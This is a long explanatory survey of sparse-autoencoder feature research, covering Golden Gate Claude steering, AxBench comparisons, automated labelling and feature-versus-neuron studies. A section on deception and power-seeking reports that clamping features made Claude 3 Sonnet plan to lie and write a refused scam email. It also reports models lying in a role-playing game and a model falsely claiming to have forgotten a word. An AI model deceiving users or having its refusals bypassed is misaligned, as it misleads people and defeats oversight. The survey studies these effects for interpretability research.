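Claude 3 Sonnet normally answers questions about its physical form by saying that it is an AI model and has none. When Anthropic clamped the bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the bridge as its body, according to the company's public summary. Lower values worked for some other features. For example, clamping the transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

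Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum activation. A negative value adds a negative multiple of the feature's direction, which the SAE's encoder could never produce. At around 100 times the maximum, positive or negative, the model typically produced nonsense, such as a single token repeated indefinitely.

Steering usually produced interesting results only when the researchers set a feature to a strength beyond any they had observed in the SAE's training data. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time, whereas ordinary text activates several related features together, as the bridge's name does. A single feature would then have to be much stronger than usual to make up for the missing ones.

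### A day of Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, later in the week that the paper came out, Anthropic's website offered a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. It was available for 24 hours, and users could switch to it by clicking a bridge logo. The company warned them that this version might behave in unexpected and even jarring ways.

The announcement includes several typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

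The programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's model for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that the name would suit the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels involved pouring warm chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination" and letting it dry, after which pedestrians could still walk across. In one conversation that a user saved, however, the model responded that it was not obsessed with the bridge and had no physical form.

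Clamping alters the activations at one layer while the model runs, without changing the input text or the weights, and the model's original behavior returns as soon as the clamping stops. A system prompt telling the model to pretend to be a bridge could produce similar answers, but it would change the activations only by adding text to the input. Fine-tuning would change the weights by training the model on further examples.

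Anthropic called this a "precise, surgical change". It is precise in that it alters only one direction, but it is very large and applies to every token, whatever the conversation is about.

Neuronpedia's *Steering* describes a public tool for trying similar steering on open models. It shows the normal and steered models' replies side by side. Users search for a feature by its description and set its strength with a slider. The tool adds a multiple of the feature's direction by default and does not clamp the feature.

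### What the replies are evidence of

The demonstration is strong evidence that the feature's direction causally affects the model's output, and that the effect concerns the bridge. The researchers had named the feature based on the text that activates it. When they then turned it up in conversations about money, pets and cooking, the model brought up the bridge. Turning up a random direction would be very unlikely to do that.

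The demonstration is weak evidence about what the feature does in ordinary text. At ten times the maximum, the later layers receive activations they never normally encounter, and they may not respond to these as they do to a strength of 3 or 4. A direction might also influence the output when strongly amplified even if the model otherwise makes little use of it. From such experiments, Anthropic concluded in its public summary that features are "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. That conclusion also needs tests at normal strength. One test is to set a feature to zero on text where it is active and check whether the model's predictions get worse, as Bricken and colleagues did for their Arabic feature.

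The replies also don't show that features are a good way to control a model. Templeton and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether features have the expected effects, and they made only one small comparison with another steering method.

### Seven cases against few-shot steering vectors

The standard alternative is a *steering vector* made from examples. Researchers average the model's activations on text that expresses a concept, subtract the average on text that does not, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model runs. This needs no SAE, but they have to choose the concept in advance.

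Templeton and colleagues took seven features that had steered the model successfully and that they could find with one or two examples. They used the same examples to make a steering vector for each concept from the middle-layer activation on the last token. They then adjusted each vector's strength by hand, lowering it when the output became nonsense and raising it when nothing changed.

The vectors worked about as well as the features in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the features steered the model usefully.

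This result is weaker evidence for features than it seems. The feature was already known to work in all seven cases, so the test could not reveal a case where only the vector worked. One or two examples are also very few for estimating an average. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that vectors made from more data might match or beat features. They expected features to be useful mainly for revealing concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

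### Twenty-nine features and their side effects

Golden Gate Claude was obviously worse than the normal model at most tasks, but nobody had measured how much steering damages a model or what else it changes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) examines both questions. The researchers chose 29 features, mostly related to social bias and politics, from the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and varied the steering factor from −20 to 20.

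On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy held up fairly well at settings between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, and a test of medical questions gave similar results. The bridge feature was not among the 29, but its best-known setting, ten times its maximum activation, is well outside this range.

*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example of the decline. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse while increasing a feature for awareness of gender bias. With no steering, the model gave several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it used "she" and added a comment on the history of the profession. At 12, it rambled about men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

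Within the safe range, Anthropic found that features often had the expected effect, but also affected other topics:

| Feature | Measure | Change between −5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | Up 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6% |
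| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | Down 47% |
| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | 3.9% |

The abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did, although it did not seem to be active on text about immigration. The gender feature had a larger effect on age bias than on gender bias. Turning it up also made answers more biased, which its name did not suggest. The name describes the topic of the text that activates the feature, and both sexist remarks and criticism of sexism are about gender bias.

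Two features, one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, had more useful effects. Turning them up reduced bias scores in all nine categories of the test. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without making the answers less accurate.

Written instructions can have side effects too. When Durmus and colleagues instructed the model to hold various views on abortion, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 13% to 83%, but the share of anti-immigration answers also varied, from 16% to 51%. Opinions on the two subjects tend to go together in the text that models learn from, which may explain part of the effect in both experiments.

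The study used only multiple-choice questions and estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so small effects are unreliable. But the large changes on unrelated topics are good evidence that the text that activates a feature doesn't fully predict the effects of steering with it.

### AxBench: five hundred concepts

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *AxBench*. They used the Gemma Scope dictionaries at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the automatic feature descriptions on Neuronpedia. The task was to make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

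GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}.$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any question makes the overall score zero. Gibberish about the bridge therefore scores zero, as does a good answer that never mentions it. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and tested it on five others.

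| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, addition | 0.165 |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, clamping | 0.088 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples and is trained both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. The difference in means is a steering vector like the ones Templeton and colleagues had tried, but made from 144 examples per concept, and it beat the features, as Templeton and colleagues had suspected it might.

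The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at least 83% of the answers failed completely on one of the three questions.

Clamping did even worse than addition. This is hard to explain, because the two make the same change wherever the feature is inactive. Wu and colleagues also found it odd that clamping at low strengths affected the model in much the same way as clamping at high strengths. The result is only weak evidence against clamping in general.

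The descriptions may be a bigger problem. A feature with a wrong description can steer the model consistently towards something else and still score zero. Wu and colleagues accept that this partly explains the low scores, since automatic descriptions often name particular words and miss more abstract concepts. They tried to correct for this by using labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, but the average score was no better, at 0.157. A feature that detects a concept well may still be bad at producing it.

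### Better labels in 2026

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated features. They labelled features in Gemma-2-9B using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". A feature received a tag if its activity on a post predicted the tag well. For each forum, the researchers discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. They then clamped each feature at an individually chosen strength.

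On several forums the features scored roughly 0.6, about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported. The improvement therefore came from choosing and labelling features differently. Jørgensen and Hansen used clamping throughout, so their result is also a reason to doubt that clamping caused the low scores in AxBench.

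The two studies tested different things, though. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and measured how well features could produce them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen started with the features and kept those that matched a popular topic well. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that no feature matches it well.

Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose with the simpler labels. Steering with features had nearly caught up on including the concept, so most of the remaining difference was in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

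### The Eiffel Tower Llama

None of these studies explains why the Golden Gate demonstration worked so well. A later project tried to reproduce it with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model. A search of layer 15 of 32 found one clear feature for the tower, with a maximum observed strength of 4.77.

The range of useful strengths was narrow and depended on the question. With 8 times the direction added, the model claimed to be a large metal structure when asked who it was. At 11 times, it answered the same question with repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11. Above 20, or about four times the maximum, the output was almost always gibberish.

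The best strength for the Eiffel Tower was around twice the maximum, far below the ten times that Templeton and colleagues had used. But multiples of the maximum are a poor unit for comparing models, because the length of the added vector relative to the activation matters more. At the best strength, the added vector was about half the activation's typical length. At ten times the maximum, it would have been about three times the typical length. If the bridge feature's maximum is small compared with Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, multiplying it by ten may have been a milder change than it sounds.

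On 400 instructions, steering at the best strength scored 0.44 on the same scale as AxBench, though with a different judge. Telling the model to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer scored 1.67. Clamping made the model mention the tower more often than addition did and harmed fluency no more, the opposite of what Wu and colleagues had found. A penalty on repeated words made the answers more fluent.

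The project also steered with eight Eiffel Tower features at once, drawn from four layers. If Templeton and colleagues are right that single features need extreme strengths because related ones are missing, this should have helped a lot, but it made only a marginal difference. The result is only weak evidence against their explanation, because all eight features were for the tower itself and may have been redundant, and the search for the best combination of strengths was noisy.

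*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a rougher replication on Llama 3.1. Turning up a coffee feature made the model write about coffee where it would otherwise have written about alcoholic drinks. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It made the model behave chaotically in early layers and had little effect in late ones. The range of useful strengths looked similar to the one Anthropic had found, but the researchers judged all these results by reading outputs and did not measure them.

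### Effects that change with strength

Demonstrating a feature at only one strength can also give a misleading picture of it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength of a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The feature appeared to represent the model's disclaimers about being an AI, based on the text that most activated it.

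Turning the feature up removed disclaimers, although it should have produced more of them. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer, but at a strength of 1,000, about two thirds of the activations' average length, none did. At 500, the model often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where turning a similar feature down made the model replace the disclaimer with fluent talk about what "we" do.

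It is unclear how common such switches are. The researchers checked the 50 features in Qwen most closely tied to its introspective style and found no other coherent case. But the strengths that changed Qwen's style also degraded its writing, so this result doesn't show that switches are rare. Testing the disclaimer feature at a single strength could have led to the wrong conclusion about it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also compared features with random directions, a control that the Golden Gate demonstration lacked. They turned down three features together and, for comparison, used random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Turning down the features made recipes and car repair instructions collapse into placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. The damage therefore depended on which directions changed as well as on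 the size of the change. Turning down any one of the three features at the same setting left the recipes and instructions intact, so testing features one at a time can miss the effects they have together.

The random directions also did damage, reducing the variety of words in the model's answers by about a third. The usual automatic checks for broken output, which look for loops and abnormal length, can miss this damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where those checks flagged no answers even though word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level. Studies that rely on such checks may therefore describe a steering strength as safe when it has already degraded the model's writing.

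## Features for abstract concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers can find text about the Golden Gate Bridge by searching for its name, and anyone can tell when a steered model mentions it. Mistakes in programs are harder to search for because they take different forms, such as a misspelt variable or a division by zero, and a faulty line often looks much like a correct one. A feature that seems to respond to mistakes may instead respond to something simpler that often appears near them, such as the word "error".

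### Separating a concept from its usual wording

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for a feature that supposedly represents reasoning. The feature should be much more active on text that contains reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on text that only borrows phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", and stay active when the reasoning is reworded. The same requirements make sense for other abstract concepts.

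Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might learn the wording instead. Suppose passages of reasoning share a cue, such as the word "wait", with a strength of 1 along one direction. Everything else that makes them reasoning also has a total length of 1, but it varies between passages and is spread over 100 directions, with a strength of about 0.1 on each. An L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ shrinks each strength by 0.2, which leaves the cue at 0.8 and removes nearly all the rest. The calculation assumes a dictionary with no features for common combinations of those directions, so it shows a risk that may not apply to every SAE.

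Their experiments suggest that the risk is real. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and text collection, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. They used Gemini 3 Pro to test 248 of the remaining features, and it found counterexamples for all of them: text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning that did not activate it.

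This test is hard to pass, because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and a feature for one narrow kind of reasoning would also fail. But a difference in activity between two kinds of text is not enough to show that a feature represents an abstract concept.

### The code error feature

Templeton and colleagues tried to rule out simpler explanations for feature 1M/1013764 in their dictionary of one million features. They began with a Python function that takes two numbers, `left` and `right`, and returns `left + rihgt`. The feature became active at the misspelt variable and stayed active almost continuously.

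The code error feature was also active on the same typo in C and in Scheme, a language with very different syntax. It was inactive on English directions containing "turn rihgt", so it is not a general typo detector. It also responded to errors that were not typos, such as `1 / 0` and a function call to repeat a message −1 times. In ordinary text, it was active on array overflows, attempts to add a string to a number and assertions that 1 equals 2.

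Most of these mistakes lead to an error message, so the feature might represent only a prediction that one will follow. The call with −1 is some evidence against this, because Python would run it without an error and print nothing. However, the model may still have predicted an error there.

Clamping the feature changed the output as the researchers expected. At three times its maximum activation, the model responded to a correct call, `add(1, 2)`, with an invented error message stating that Python cannot add two integers. At −5 times the maximum, the model ignored the misspelt variable and gave the answer 3. When the researchers also added the symbol that marks a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. A feature for error messages could explain why the model invented or omitted them, but the corrected spelling suggests that the feature is connected to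 the bug itself. Templeton and colleagues warn that the correction depended on details of the prompt.

These few hand-written examples are good evidence that the feature responds to several kinds of error, but they don't show how many errors it misses. The researchers suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

In a larger study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) tested whether features can predict that a model is about to write faulty code. They searched Gemma-2-2B's features using short Python problems, measuring the features' strengths before the model had written any code. The best feature for predicting failure had an F1 score of 0.821, which they call reliable. But the model failed about 70% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would also score about 0.82. The feature's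 area under the ROC curve, a measure less sensitive to this imbalance, was about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

Steering with another feature fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At those rates, out of 1,000 problems, it would fix about 28 programs and break about 44. This is evidence against the idea that a feature for code errors would make a model a better programmer. It is still consistent with the results for Claude 3 Sonnet, since recognising a bug in existing code is easier than predicting one.

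### The addition feature

Feature 1M/697189 responds to the names of functions that add numbers. It was active on a function called `bar` when the function added numbers, but not when it multiplied them.

Templeton and colleagues then removed the addition from `bar`. They wrote two nearly identical programs, both containing a function `foo` that adds and a function `goo` that multiplies. `bar` calls `foo` in one program and `goo` in the other. The feature was active on `bar` only in the program where `bar` calls `foo`. The line that uses `bar` is the same in both programs and contains no plus sign, so the feature's response must depend on what the earlier code makes `bar` do.

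The researchers also clamped the feature at five times its maximum while the model evaluated a function that multiplies 1 by 2. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and said that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Merely damaging the model's arithmetic would be unlikely to produce that explanation.

The paired programs are some of the paper's best evidence for an abstract feature because they are nearly identical except for the operation. However, there are only a handful of them, and they are all very short. Addition inside a loop or through a library function would be a harder test.

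### Attribution and ablation

Researchers can use *ablation* to test whether the model relies on a feature when processing a particular text. They set the feature to zero at one token and rerun the rest of the model.

Templeton and colleagues used the unfinished text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", which the model should continue with "sad" and not "happy". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Let $M$ be the logit for "sad" minus the logit for "happy". If a feature has strength $f$ and direction $d$ on some token with activation $x$, its ablation effect is

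$$M(x) - M(x - f\,d).$$

This takes a separate run for every active feature on every token. With up to 300 active features per token, a text of 15 tokens could need 4,500 runs. *Attribution* estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient $g$, which measures how quickly $M$ changes as the activation moves in each direction:

$$\text{attribution} = f\,(g \cdot d).$$

For example, if a feature has strength 4 and $g \cdot d$ is 0.5, removing it should lower the lead of "sad" by about 2. The estimate would be exact if $M$ changed at a constant rate as the feature's strength changed. It can fail when an effect levels off. If raising the feature from 0 to 1 changes $M$ a lot but raising it further changes nothing, the gradient at strength 4 is zero, and attribution misses a feature that ablation would detect.

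In the example, the same two features ranked highest by both methods. One responds to a need or desire to be alone and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness and was active on "John feels", before the model had produced an emotion word. The model had therefore partly inferred John's mood by the middle layer, while later layers were still using what he had said.

The most active features were less informative. Excluding features active on the marker at the start of the text, the feature for wanting to be alone was again the most active, but the next two responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone".

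In a second example, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which requires several steps. The researchers compared the logits for "Sacramento" and "Albany". The five features with the largest ablation effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation strength, and the California feature 97th. When the question instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This comparison is a useful control because features for general background knowledge about Bryant would probably have mattered in both cases.

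Across these two texts, attribution correlated with ablation effects at about 0.81, while activation strength correlated at only 0.12. Listing a model's most active features is therefore not enough to explain why it gave an answer. The exact figures may not hold for other texts, since two is a very small sample.

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other comparison tokens, they sometimes found features for trivia questions or places in general. On some other texts, the important features mostly represented the input or output and revealed no interesting steps in between. The researchers suspect that in these cases the relevant computation happens in other layers.

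### Deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and bias

Anthropic's researchers also looked for features related to ways a model could cause harm. They usually wrote prompts about a topic, looked at the most active features and discarded any that were also active on contrasting prompts. They found many, including features for deceiving people, seizing power, biding one's time, flattery, racist claims and biological weapons.

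Several of these features respond to more than particular words. The feature for backdoors in code was also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. The researchers then clamped some of the features:

| Feature | Multiple of maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | 5 | The model wrote a program with a buffer overflow |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | It called a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" a genius |
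| Secrecy | 5 | It planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | It wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | It alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |

Like the bridge demonstration, these examples are weak evidence about what the features do at normal strength. The researchers chose both the features and the examples, and they did not report how often steering failed. The last two settings are also beyond the range in which Anthropic later found the model kept most of its general knowledge.

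In one example, with features at their ordinary strength, a user asked how to make methamphetamine and the model refused. The feature with the largest attribution for the word "cannot" in the refusal responds to text about drugs, credit card theft, violence and abuse. A feature for harmful content can thus contribute to a refusal, so its activity is not necessarily a warning sign.

Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A model trained on many stories of betrayal should have features for betrayal. They write that their work does not show any of the features to be useful for safety, and that the more interesting question is when the features become active, which later audits of models investigated.

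"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes one test of deception. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, the model replied that it had, which is impossible while the word is still in its input. A feature for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Clamping this feature at twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer. The test used only one prompt, and a feature that responds to any dilemma would not reliably detect lies.

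A later experiment on open models supports the distinction between lying and text about lying. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game they could probably win only by lying about their role. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma 2 model, features with labels such as "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies, although one for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception features up or down did not stop the lying, although the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

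The samples were small, and the automatic labels may have been wrong. The features may also collectively contain information about lying even if no single feature tracks it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that classifiers using SAE features from Gemma-2-27B detected deception as well as, or slightly worse than, classifiers using the original activations.

Templeton and colleagues also cautioned that a feature's effects might differ from what the text that activates it suggests. They had seen no evidence of this in May 2024, but five months later Anthropic found such side effects in the same model.

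### The assistant persona

Some features were active on almost any conversation with Claude 3 Sonnet. In ordinary text, one of them, 1M/80091, responds to dialogue with labelled speakers and to the idea of an assistant. Templeton and colleagues speculate that it plays an important role in representing the model's assistant persona.

The main evidence for this interpretation is another steering example. When asked who it was, the model normally said it was an AI made by Anthropic. When the feature was clamped at −2 times its maximum, it said it was a person who was there to help. The change fits the interpretation, but the model still offered help, so it had not fully dropped the assistant role.

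*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives broader evidence that a model's default persona can correspond to a direction in activation space. Certain prompts moved models away from the assistant end of that direction, and some ordinary conversations did so gradually. This makes an assistant feature more plausible, but it is not evidence that 1M/80091 is that feature.

The researchers also asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions such as how it felt and what was going on in its head. They removed features that were also active on a question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts and souls, robots, being trapped, AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and people giving an insincere "I'm fine".

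Templeton and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of its persona draws on common ideas about AI and is heavily anthropomorphised. They warn that this does not imply consciousness or malicious goals. A model may use features for emotions to generate a statement that it has no emotions, and a feature for dangerous AI to generate an explanation that its training was meant to make it harmless.

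## Labelling features and comparing them with neurons

Nobody can study 12 million features as closely as Templeton and colleagues studied the code error feature, so researchers label most features using *automated interpretability*, in which one language model describes a feature and another tests the description. The test scores are the main evidence that features in general are interpretable, not just a few well-chosen ones.

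### From activating text to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on a large body of text and collect passages where the feature is active, marking the active tokens.
2. Show some of these passages to a language model and ask for a short description, the feature's *label*.
3. Give the label and some new passages to a judge, usually another language model, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
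4. Compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

In *simulation scoring*, the judge predicts a feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Cunningham and colleagues scored their features this way. In *detection scoring*, the judge only predicts whether the feature is active somewhere in a passage, and the score is the share of correct answers. Detection scoring takes much less compute because the judge gives one answer per passage instead of one per token.

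Detection scoring and simulation scoring make different mistakes. Suppose a feature responds to full stops in legal contracts and its label is "legal contracts". Detection scoring would give this label a perfect score, since the judge would pick the right passages. Simulation scoring would expose the error, because the judge would predict activity on words like "tenant" and "liability", where the feature is inactive. But simulation scoring can also give a good label a low score. The judge can't tell from the label "The Golden Gate Bridge" whether the feature is stronger on "Gate" or on "Bridge", and a wrong guess lowers the correlation.

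### How a vague label can score well

A label can be far too broad and still do well on either test. For example, a feature might be active only on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and a detection test might use ten passages that activate it and ten that don't. The label "famous landmarks" fits all ten bridge passages. If the other ten are random text, perhaps one mentions the Taj Mahal, so the judge makes one mistake in twenty. If they are all about other landmarks, the judge makes ten mistakes.

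| Label | Accuracy against random text | Accuracy against text on other landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| "The Golden Gate Bridge" | 100% | 100% |
| "Famous landmarks" | 95% | 50% |

The 95% would also be misleading about how well the label predicts the feature's activation on ordinary text. If one passage in 100 mentions a famous landmark and one in 10,000 mentions the bridge, only 1% of the passages that fit the label activate the feature.

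Simulation scores are forgiving too. If a rare feature is either on or off, and the label covers every token where it is on plus some where it is off, the correlation is about

$$\sqrt{\text{share of predicted tokens that are correct}}.$$

A label twice as broad as it should be therefore scores about 0.71, and one four times as broad scores 0.5. So a high score shows that a label is related to what the feature responds to. Testing whether the label is specific requires passages that fit its general topic but don't activate the feature.

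### Searching labelled dictionaries

Neuronpedia, the public site whose labels AxBench used, hosts dictionaries for many open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Each feature has a page with its label, and users can search the labels by meaning.

Some labels are barely usable. A small Gemini model labelled one feature at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". The feature may respond to four unrelated things, or the labelling model may have listed whatever was in its examples. The examples on Neuronpedia's page come from 16,384 passages of 128 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A feature as rare as those near the frequency threshold of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would probably not appear in a sample of that size.

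Searching also requires knowing what to look for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool for browsing features instead. It turns each label into a vector that represents its meaning and arranges the vectors on a map with several levels of detail, so a user can start from a broad group such as punctuation and zoom in on a feature for dashes. The tool is meant for millions of features, but the paper demonstrates it on 36,864, from one layer of the small open model SmolLM2.

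The tool places features on the map by their labels rather than their directions in the model, so the map's quality is limited by the quality of the labels. GPT5-mini wrote each label from the 16 passages where the feature was most active. One label covers file extensions, the "M" in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The prompt marked active tokens with double angle brackets, and several labels mistakenly describe these brackets as part of the text. As a result, the map shows "placeholder markers" as a small group of concepts next to Java annotations.

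### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues used simulation scoring to compare 100 random features with 100 random MLP neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions and predicted activations on held-out text. On average, the features scored significantly higher. They also scored higher for specificity, on the same scale from 0 to 3 the researchers had used for the bridge feature. The researchers also read through 50 random features and 50 random neurons themselves, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts.

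This is better evidence about ordinary features than the bridge and code error examples are, because the researchers chose these features at random. But the judge was a 2024 model, and later work suggests that neurons need more careful explanations than it could give.

The researchers also checked whether the SAE's features merely duplicated individual neurons. A feature in the residual stream might just follow one neuron from an earlier layer, in which case training an SAE would have wasted compute. For a random subset of features in the dictionary of one million, they calculated the correlation between each feature and every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The text that activated these neurons had almost nothing in common with the text that activated the features.

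### Is a correlation of 0.3 low?

Robert Huben thought a correlation of 0.3 was remarkably high. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, he simulated 240,000 neurons with random activity on 100,000 tokens, and the highest correlation with an unrelated feature never reached 0.02. He concluded that features are far more correlated with neurons than they would be by chance.

His figure is easy to verify. With 100,000 tokens, the correlation between two unrelated quantities is typically about 0.003 in either direction, and the largest of 240,000 such correlations is about 0.015. (His formula for the number of neurons actually gives 2.3 million, but this would only raise the maximum to about 0.016.)

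The features and neurons are related, as expected, because earlier neurons help produce the activations that the SAE analyses. Templeton and colleagues asked whether a single neuron could replace a feature, and a correlation of 0.3 means that the neuron accounts for only 9% of the variance in the feature's strength. If a feature were the sum of 11 independent neurons with equal weight, it would have a correlation of about 0.3 with each of them. One commenter on Huben's post was more struck by the 18% of features whose best-matching neuron had a correlation above 0.3, and suggested that some of these features correspond to neurons that are already monosemantic.

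A neuron can also match a feature well despite a low correlation, because correlation counts weak activations as well as strong ones. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 on one token in 100. A neuron's output rises by 1 on exactly those tokens but also fluctuates at random on every token, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation is then only 0.31, yet the feature is active on over 90% of the tokens where the neuron's output exceeds 1. The researchers read through the best matches, and their findings suggest that such cases were not usual in Claude 3 Sonnet. Still, whether a neuron counts as a match depends on how much weight weak activations get, which became a central issue in the 2026 debate about neurons.

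### Dictionaries for random networks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether features get high scores only when the language model has been trained. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and ran the usual labelling and scoring procedure. The features scored about as well as those from trained transformers, and measures such as reconstruction accuracy were also broadly similar.

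The activations of a transformer with random weights still depend on the text, even though the weights encode nothing about language. The token "file" produces a similar activation each time it occurs, and the token is rare enough for an SAE to learn a feature for it. The label "the word *file*" then predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly. Bricken and colleagues had seen many such features in their model with shuffled weights.

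A high automated score is evidence that a feature's activity follows a pattern someone can describe, but very little evidence that the language model learned or uses that pattern. The comparison with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet is still partly valid because the features and neurons came from the same trained model, but simple features for single tokens could have raised the features' average score. The bridge feature is stronger evidence of learning, since there is no reason to expect a network with random weights to give similar activations to a photograph of the bridge and to its Chinese name.

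Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three baselines. Each baseline fixes either the feature directions or the pattern of feature activity at random values, and the rest is trained on real activations.

| Test | Trained SAEs | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
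| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last two tests resemble some of those in SAEBench. Random directions did only slightly worse than trained ones, but they should do much worse if training finds the directions that the model uses. In a separate experiment on artificial data with known factors, SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the factors.

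The last result is a reason for caution about Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance. Explained variance doesn't measure how many of the learned directions are correct, and even a score of 0.90 means little without a random baseline's score on the same test. The result doesn't establish that trained features are no better than random ones, because the baselines had trained parts and the tests may be so easy that bad dictionaries also do well.

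### The case for reading neurons directly

These controls weaken the evidence for SAE features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed the other half of the argument, the claim that neurons are too tangled to read. He had co-written the 2020 work that made polysemantic neurons famous, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argues that he and most of the field misread the evidence.

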